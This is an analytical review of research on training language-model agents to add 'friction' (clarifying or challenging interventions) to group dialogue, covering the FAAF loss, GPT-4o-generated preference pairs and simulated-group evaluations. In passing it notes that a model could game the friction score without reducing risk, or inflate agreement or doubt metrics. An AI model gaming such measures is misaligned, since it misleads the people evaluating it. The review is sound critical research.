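Generic hedging doesn't count, and neither does hesitation without a purpose. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy argue that an intervention is an action and not a style of answering, because it changes the state of the conversation, costs the user time, and may only pay off several turns later. They therefore split the policy into two steps:

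$$\pi(a, y \mid h) = \pi(a \mid h)\,\pi(y \mid h, a)$$

Given the history $h$, the model first picks a type of action $a$ and then the words $y$. The formal list has five actions: answer, clarify, verify, redirect and refuse. Challenges fall under verify and redirect, and meta-dialogue falls under clarify and redirect.

Preference training can make a particular clarifying question more likely without making the model ask for clarification more often. Suppose a model asks for clarification 20% of the time and, when it does, uses one particular question 10% of the time. That question has a probability of 0.02. Training can double this probability by making the model clarify twice as often, or by making it use this question twice as often when it clarifies. A loss based on the probability of the whole reply can't distinguish the two.

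Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy's own method for preference pairs has this problem. It labels replies by their friction and then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid h)}{\pi(y^- \mid h)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen reply and $y^-$ the rejected one. This is DPO without the reference model or β, and it uses only whole-reply probabilities. The theory treats the choice to intervene as a separate decision, but this loss doesn't train it separately.

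### Scoring useful and harmful friction

To label the pairs, the method needs a measure of whether holding up the task was worthwhile. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy define a friction functional, a score with a useful part and a harmful part:

$$F = F^+ - F^-, \qquad F^+ = w_5\,\mathrm{InfoGain}$$

$$F^- = w_1\,\mathrm{Unc} + w_2\,\mathrm{Contr} + w_3\,\mathrm{Haz} + w_4\,\mathrm{ValConf}$$

They illustrate it with a person who tells an agent to put a red block on the tall stack next to the blue block. There are two tall stacks and two blue blocks, so the instruction is ambiguous. These are their ratings for an agent that places the block without asking:

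| Component | What it measures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration (Unc) | Gap between the confidence expressed and the estimated chance of being right | High |
| Contradiction (Contr) | Conflict with the earlier dialogue | Low at first |
| Hazard (Haz) | Severity of any violation, or here the damage from a misplaced block | High |
| Value conflict (ValConf) | How far the reply imposes one reading of what the user wants | High |
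| Information gain (InfoGain) | Expected drop in uncertainty | Near zero |

Asking which stack the user means has low miscalibration, low value conflict and high information gain. If the two stacks are equally likely and the question settles which one the user means, the information gain is log 2, or 0.69. Value conflict is a KL divergence between the user's likely intentions before and after the reply. If placing the block shifts the odds from 50–50 to 95–5, the value conflict is 0.83.

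In a preference pair, the chosen reply must have both a higher $F^+$ and a lower $F^-$ than the rejected one. This avoids weighing $F^+$ against $F^-$, but the four harmful components still need weights, and the paper doesn't set any.

Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy also derive a condition under which clarification is better than a direct answer:

$$\lambda C < \eta\,(R_{\mathrm{answer}} - R_{\mathrm{clarify}})$$

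Here $C$ is the burden of the interruption, each $R$ is the expected later risk, and λ and η set how much the burden and risk matter. This rule resembles the earlier one for when a question is worth a user's time, but it omits any immediate benefit of answering, so it holds only if both actions are equally useful at the time. If a direct answer also completes part of the task, the drop in risk from interrupting must also make up for delaying that work.

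The paper reports no large-scale results and acknowledges that a model could learn to raise the score without reducing real risk. One of the proposed evaluation measures is open to the same problem. It counts the contradictions that a model later repairs, so a model that contradicts itself five times and repairs all five scores 5, while a model that never contradicts itself scores 0.

### Two policies in one objective

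The Frictional Agent Alignment Framework (FAAF), from Nath, Graff and colleagues, applies the preference-pair approach to group work. Its objective has two policies. One describes the frictive state in words, and the other writes an intervention in response:

$$\min_{\pi_\phi}\max_{\pi_f}\; \mathbb{E}\big[P(f \succ \phi \mid x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_f \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

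Here $x$ is the dialogue so far, $\phi$ is the description of the frictive state, and $f$ is the intervention. $P(f \succ \phi \mid x)$ is the probability that an expert would rather make the intervention than leave the frictive state alone. The intervention policy is trained to raise this probability and the state policy is trained to lower it, which pushes the state policy toward conflicts that are hard to resolve. The objective penalizes both policies for moving away from the reference model.

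For a given frictive state, the best intervention policy follows the RLHF formula, with $P(f \succ \phi \mid x)$ replacing the reward, as in IPO. The best state policy then gives each description a probability proportional to its reference probability divided by $Z(\phi, x)$, the normalising term in that formula.

Suppose the reference model gives two descriptions equal probability. Experts would prefer to intervene 90% of the time for the first and 50% for the second, whatever the intervention. At β = 1, $Z$ is 2.46 for the first description and 1.65 for the second, so the state policy chooses the second 60% of the time.

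Nath and colleagues derive a loss from the solution of this game and use it to train a single model on a fixed set of pairs, rather than training two models against each other.

### A loss with two margins

For each preference pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FAAF}} = \big(1 - \beta(\Delta R + \Delta R')\big)^2$$

$\Delta R$ is the usual margin between the chosen and rejected interventions when the prompt contains both the dialogue and the description of the frictive state. $\Delta R'$ is the same margin when the prompt contains only the dialogue. The loss is zero when the two margins add up to 1/β. With only one margin, the loss would be the same as IPO's, apart from constants.

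The team used β = 10 and averaged log-probabilities over tokens, so the target is 0.1 per token. A typical intervention in the Wason data has about 24 tokens, so if both responses are that long, the two margins need to add up to 2.4 in ordinary log-probability, for example 1.2 each.

Lower values of β set a much higher target. At β = 0.01, the target is 100 per token, which no useful model could reach. When the team set β to 5 or below, the policy improved briefly and then deteriorated, giving the chosen interventions low probability. The log-probabilities of chosen interventions tended to fall while the margins grew, as in likelihood displacement. FAAF does not prevent this because its loss contains only margins.

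DPO has particular difficulty with frictive states because both interventions in a pair respond to the same description of the state. If the model writes that description before intervening, the description's log-probability cancels from the margin. FAAF's second margin doesn't contain this log-probability either. Nath and colleagues see that margin as a fallback that lets the model learn from the dialogue which intervention is better, even if the description is poor. The second margin also matches the test conditions, in which every model received only the dialogue.

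The paper's proof that only one policy minimises the loss misses a case. The loss depends only on the sum of the margins, so one can start from any solution and raise an intervention's score when the description is present, then lower it by the same amount when the description is absent, without changing the loss. Margins of 0.05 and 0.05 per token reach the target, but so do margins of 0 and 0.1, where the description has no effect on the preference. The loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses the frictive state.

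### Pairs written to order

There is little natural friction to learn from. DeliData, a collection of 500 group conversations about the Wason task, averages 3.46 probing interventions per group, or about one utterance in ten. The Weights Task dataset, in which groups of three use a balance scale to work out the weights of coloured blocks, has ten groups, with about four friction interventions in each.

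The team therefore had GPT-4o write the pairs. For DeliData, GPT-4o read 15 utterances at a time, looked for frictive states, and wrote two interventions for each, giving a reason and a score for both. This gave 6,238 training pairs. A program then made ten altered copies of each pair by swapping vowels for other vowels, even numbers for other even numbers, and odd for odd. This brought the total to 68,618 pairs, but the copies add no new disagreements or ways of intervening.

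For the Weights Task, GPT-4o wrote about 3,400 complete conversations between three characters with assigned personality traits. At each frictive state, it also wrote and scored six interventions. The team paired the lowest-scoring intervention with each higher-scoring one, which produced about 56,700 pairs.

For DeliData, GPT-4o was prompted to write a preferred intervention and a less preferred one. It therefore wrote one to be worse, whereas an annotator would choose between two that were both meant to be good. GPT-4o scored the preferred interventions 8.03 out of 10 on average and the less preferred ones 3.96. The prompts for both tasks also contained the correct solution, which an agent helping a real group may not have.

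Preference labels can favor an intervention that questions a true belief. In one Weights Task pair, the group has guessed that all the weights are multiples of ten but is unsure about the purple block. The chosen intervention suggests checking the guess and adds, "Maybe the purple block doesn't fit this pattern." The rejected one speculates that the weights might be random. The purple block weighs 30 grams, so the guess is right, and both interventions cast doubt on it. The chosen one is still better because it leads the group to a measurement that would settle the matter, but a model can't learn from this pair which beliefs deserve doubt.

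Two undergraduates checked 50 pairs from each task, choosing the intervention in each pair that would better provoke reflection and help the group advance without giving away the solution. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.92 for DeliData and 0.58 for the Weights Task. If both answers were equally common, these values correspond to agreement on about 96% and 79% of pairs. Nath and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's labels match human judgment, but agreement between two annotators wouldn't by itself establish that.

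The annotators didn't agree on what made an intervention better. When they rated each one for reasoning, specificity and how thought-provoking it was, kappa fell to 0.21 for DeliData and 0.004 for the Weights Task. As with the PRISM ratings, people made fairly consistent choices without a consistent account of why. Nath and colleagues suggest that specific detail, which AI judges often reward, may not be desirable in group work if it repeats what everyone knows.

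### What GPT-4o preferred

Nath and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in several ways, starting with supervised fine-tuning on highly rated interventions. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's interventions with those of the fine-tuned model. These are the shares of comparisons that each one won overall:

| Test dialogues | PPO | IPO | DPO | FAAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeliData | 68.9% | 70.1% | 70.8% | 75.7% |
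| Weights Task, simulated | 73.6% | 83.0% | 82.9% | 91.5% |
| Weights Task, original | 76.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% | 90.9% |

FAAF clearly leads on the first two sets. On the original Weights Task dialogues, which are transcripts of real groups, its lead over DPO is within the margin of error. Those percentages and error ranges fit a sample of about 100 comparisons, so the gap amounts to one or two wins.

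GPT-4o also rated seven qualities of the interventions. On the original dialogues, it judged FAAF's interventions more thought-provoking than the fine-tuned model's in 90.9% of comparisons, compared with 79.0% for DPO's. DPO did better on actionability, beating the fine-tuned model in 92.0% of comparisons, compared with 81.8% for FAAF. These results are compatible because an intervention can make people think without telling them what to do next. Which quality matters more depends on whether the group is overconfident or stuck.

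To find out what each margin contributed, the team trained versions of FAAF with only one of them. A small reward model, trained on the same GPT-4o pairs, compared these versions directly with DPO and IPO:

| Version of FAAF | Test dialogues | Wins against DPO | Wins against IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only ($\Delta R'$) | DeliData | 74.0% | 53.6% |
| With frictive state ($\Delta R$) | DeliData | 73.2% | 54.2% |
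| Both margins | DeliData | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| Dialogue only ($\Delta R'$) | Weights, simulated | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| With frictive state ($\Delta R$) | Weights, simulated | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| Both margins | Weights, simulated | 72.8% | 73.7% |
| Dialogue only ($\Delta R'$) | Weights, original | 76.0% | 58.0% |
| With frictive state ($\Delta R$) | Weights, original | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Both margins | Weights, original | 74.0% | 74.0% |

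Nath and colleagues conclude that combining the two margins is crucial. The comparison with IPO on DeliData supports this, since using both raised the win rate by about 25 points. But the version whose loss left out the description of the frictive state did nearly as well against DPO as the full version, and slightly better on the original Weights Task dialogues. Most of the advantage over DPO therefore can't come from including that description.

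Some of FAAF's advantage over DPO and IPO may come from the training settings. The team tried four values of β for FAAF, while DPO and IPO used default settings with a learning rate ten times as high. A FAAF loss with one margin is nearly the same as IPO's, yet both one-margin versions beat IPO about 70% of the time on the simulated Weights Task. This large a difference suggests that the settings mattered, as they did in other comparisons of preference losses.

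The meaning of "friction" in these results also depends heavily on GPT-4o, which wrote the pairs, scored them and judged the outcome. One of the seven qualities was similarity to its own preferred interventions. The reward model isn't an independent check, because it learned from the same labels. The team argues that choosing between two new interventions reduces GPT-4o's bias, but if GPT-4o's judgments about what makes people reflect are wrong, the error could affect every stage.

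The judge read a recorded dialogue up to a certain point and rated what the model would have said next. No group received these interventions, so the "impact" score is a prediction of how a group would respond, not a measurement. The results show that FAAF learned to write friction that GPT-4o rates highly. Nath and colleagues leave tests with live groups to future work.

### Groups that reinterpret an intervention

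In a follow-up, *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, three of the same researchers let the conversation continue (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025). They start from the observation that people don't always take a suggestion as the speaker meant it. In their Wason example, an agent correctly suggests turning over an odd-numbered card but doesn't mention leaving the even one alone. A player adds the 7 to the group's choice of A and 4, and the group's answer is wrong because it includes the unnecessary 4.

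They model this with a modified-action Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent picks an action and the action changes the state. Here, the collaborators can turn the action into a different one first:

$$P_A(a \mid s) = \sum_{a'} \pi^I(a' \mid s)\,\pi^C(a \mid s, a')$$

The intervention agent $\pi^I$ chooses $a'$ in dialogue state $s$, and the collaborators $\pi^C$ turn it into $a$.

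Suppose a direct hint leads a group to the right answer 90% of the time if the group takes it as intended and 20% of the time if it doesn't. A question succeeds 70% of the time if taken as intended and 60% if not. The hint is better for a group that always understands. If half of the groups reinterpret what they hear, the question is better, succeeding 65% of the time compared with 55% for the hint.

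Nath and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO find the best policy for the unmodified actions, without accounting for how collaborators modify them. This is a reason to expect problems with DPO and IPO, but it doesn't explain why FAAF would do better. FAAF learns from the same pairs, and its loss also has no term for the collaborators' response. Nath and colleagues write that FAAF explicitly models reinterpretation, but its loss doesn't support that claim.

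To test the agents, they ran 50 conversations of ten turns on each task. Separate copies of GPT-4o-mini played the participants, and a trained Llama model intervened at every turn. In a second condition, the participants had instructions to acknowledge each intervention but not to use its suggestions in their next action. GPT-4o extracted the group's answers and the claims that its members agreed on. For the Weights Task, the score is the number of agreed claims, with a penalty for false ones:

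| Intervention agent | Wason correct, standard | Wason correct, suggestions not used | Weights score, standard | Weights score, suggestions not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.5% | 28.3% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| PPO | 40.9% | 38.2% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Imitation of selected dialogues | 36.9% | 47.4% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| IPO | 35.2% | 39.1% | 3.3 | 3.6 |
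| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% | 4.6 | 7.8 |

Groups with the FAAF agent got the most Wason answers right in both conditions. On the standard Weights Task, DPO scored slightly higher than FAAF. Groups with the DPO agent agreed on more claims, but on average 16.6% of those claims were false, compared with 7.1% with FAAF.

Agreement and changes of mind were poor guides to success. In the standard Wason condition, groups with DPO agreed on slightly more than groups with FAAF but got fewer answers right. Participants changed their minds most often with PPO (32% of the time, against 27% with FAAF), yet improved least on their initial answers. A model trained to maximise either measure could learn to create hasty agreement or needless doubt.

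On each task, four of the six agents had better results when the participants didn't use their suggestions, although this second condition was meant to make the task harder. Nath and colleagues credit FAAF with recovering through later interventions, which could explain why its results held up but not why they improved. Perhaps participants who couldn't adopt a suggestion did more of their own reasoning, which friction is meant to encourage. The instruction may also have changed their behaviour in other ways. The main comparisons include no groups without an agent, so they don't show whether groups did better with any of the six agents than without one.

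The differences between agents are also less certain than they look. The reported standard errors on Wason accuracy are about one percentage point, which would require roughly 2,500 independent answers. The study had 50 conversations per setting, and answers within a conversation depend on one another. If each conversation counted as one independent answer, the standard error would be about 7 points, as large as FAAF's lead over DPO in the standard condition.

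The participants were also language models. The Wason puzzle is probably in GPT-4o-mini's training data, and the model doesn't get tired, embarrassed or annoyed by repeated interruptions. The study is better evidence than ratings of single interventions because it measured whether groups reached the right answer, but how people would react to the same agents is still unknown.

### When to say nothing

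The FAAF paper acknowledges that too much friction can halt a collaboration. A badly trained agent can also derail a group with misleading or irrelevant questions, and the paper includes examples from the DPO, PPO and fine-tuned models. Even good interventions tend to become less useful as they accumulate. For example, if a group has a 40% chance of failing, the first question might cut this to 25%, the second to 20% and the third to 19%. If each interruption does as much harm as a 4-point increase in the risk of failure, only the first two questions are worth asking.

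FAAF's training pairs contain no information about when to stay silent. Its objective compares making an intervention with leaving the frictive state alone, but each pair compares two interventions. The derivation assumes that the chosen intervention is always better than silence and the rejected one never is. However, GPT-4o gave the rejected interventions in the simulated Weights Task an average score of 6 out of 10, so many were probably better than silence.

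The roleplay study doesn't fill this gap, because its agents had to intervene at every turn. They intervened ten times in ten turns, whereas the human groups in DeliData had three or four interventions in a whole conversation. If intervening is an action, as Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy argue, these experiments tested only how well a model carries it out, not whether it can choose the right moment.

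Nath and colleagues suggest two safeguards. A separate planning system could allow friction only when the task seems at risk, or a fixed rule could limit the agent to one intervention per set number of utterances. The fixed rule is simple, but it could block a necessary question that comes just after a trivial one.

A developer could also include silence as a possible response in the training data. At each frictive state, the conversation would continue once with an intervention and once without. The intervention would become the chosen response only if it improved the group's result enough to justify the delay. Some pairs should come from moments when the group is already right, so that the model can learn to leave a sound belief alone. Testing the model would require comparing the answers and completion times of human groups with and without the agent.
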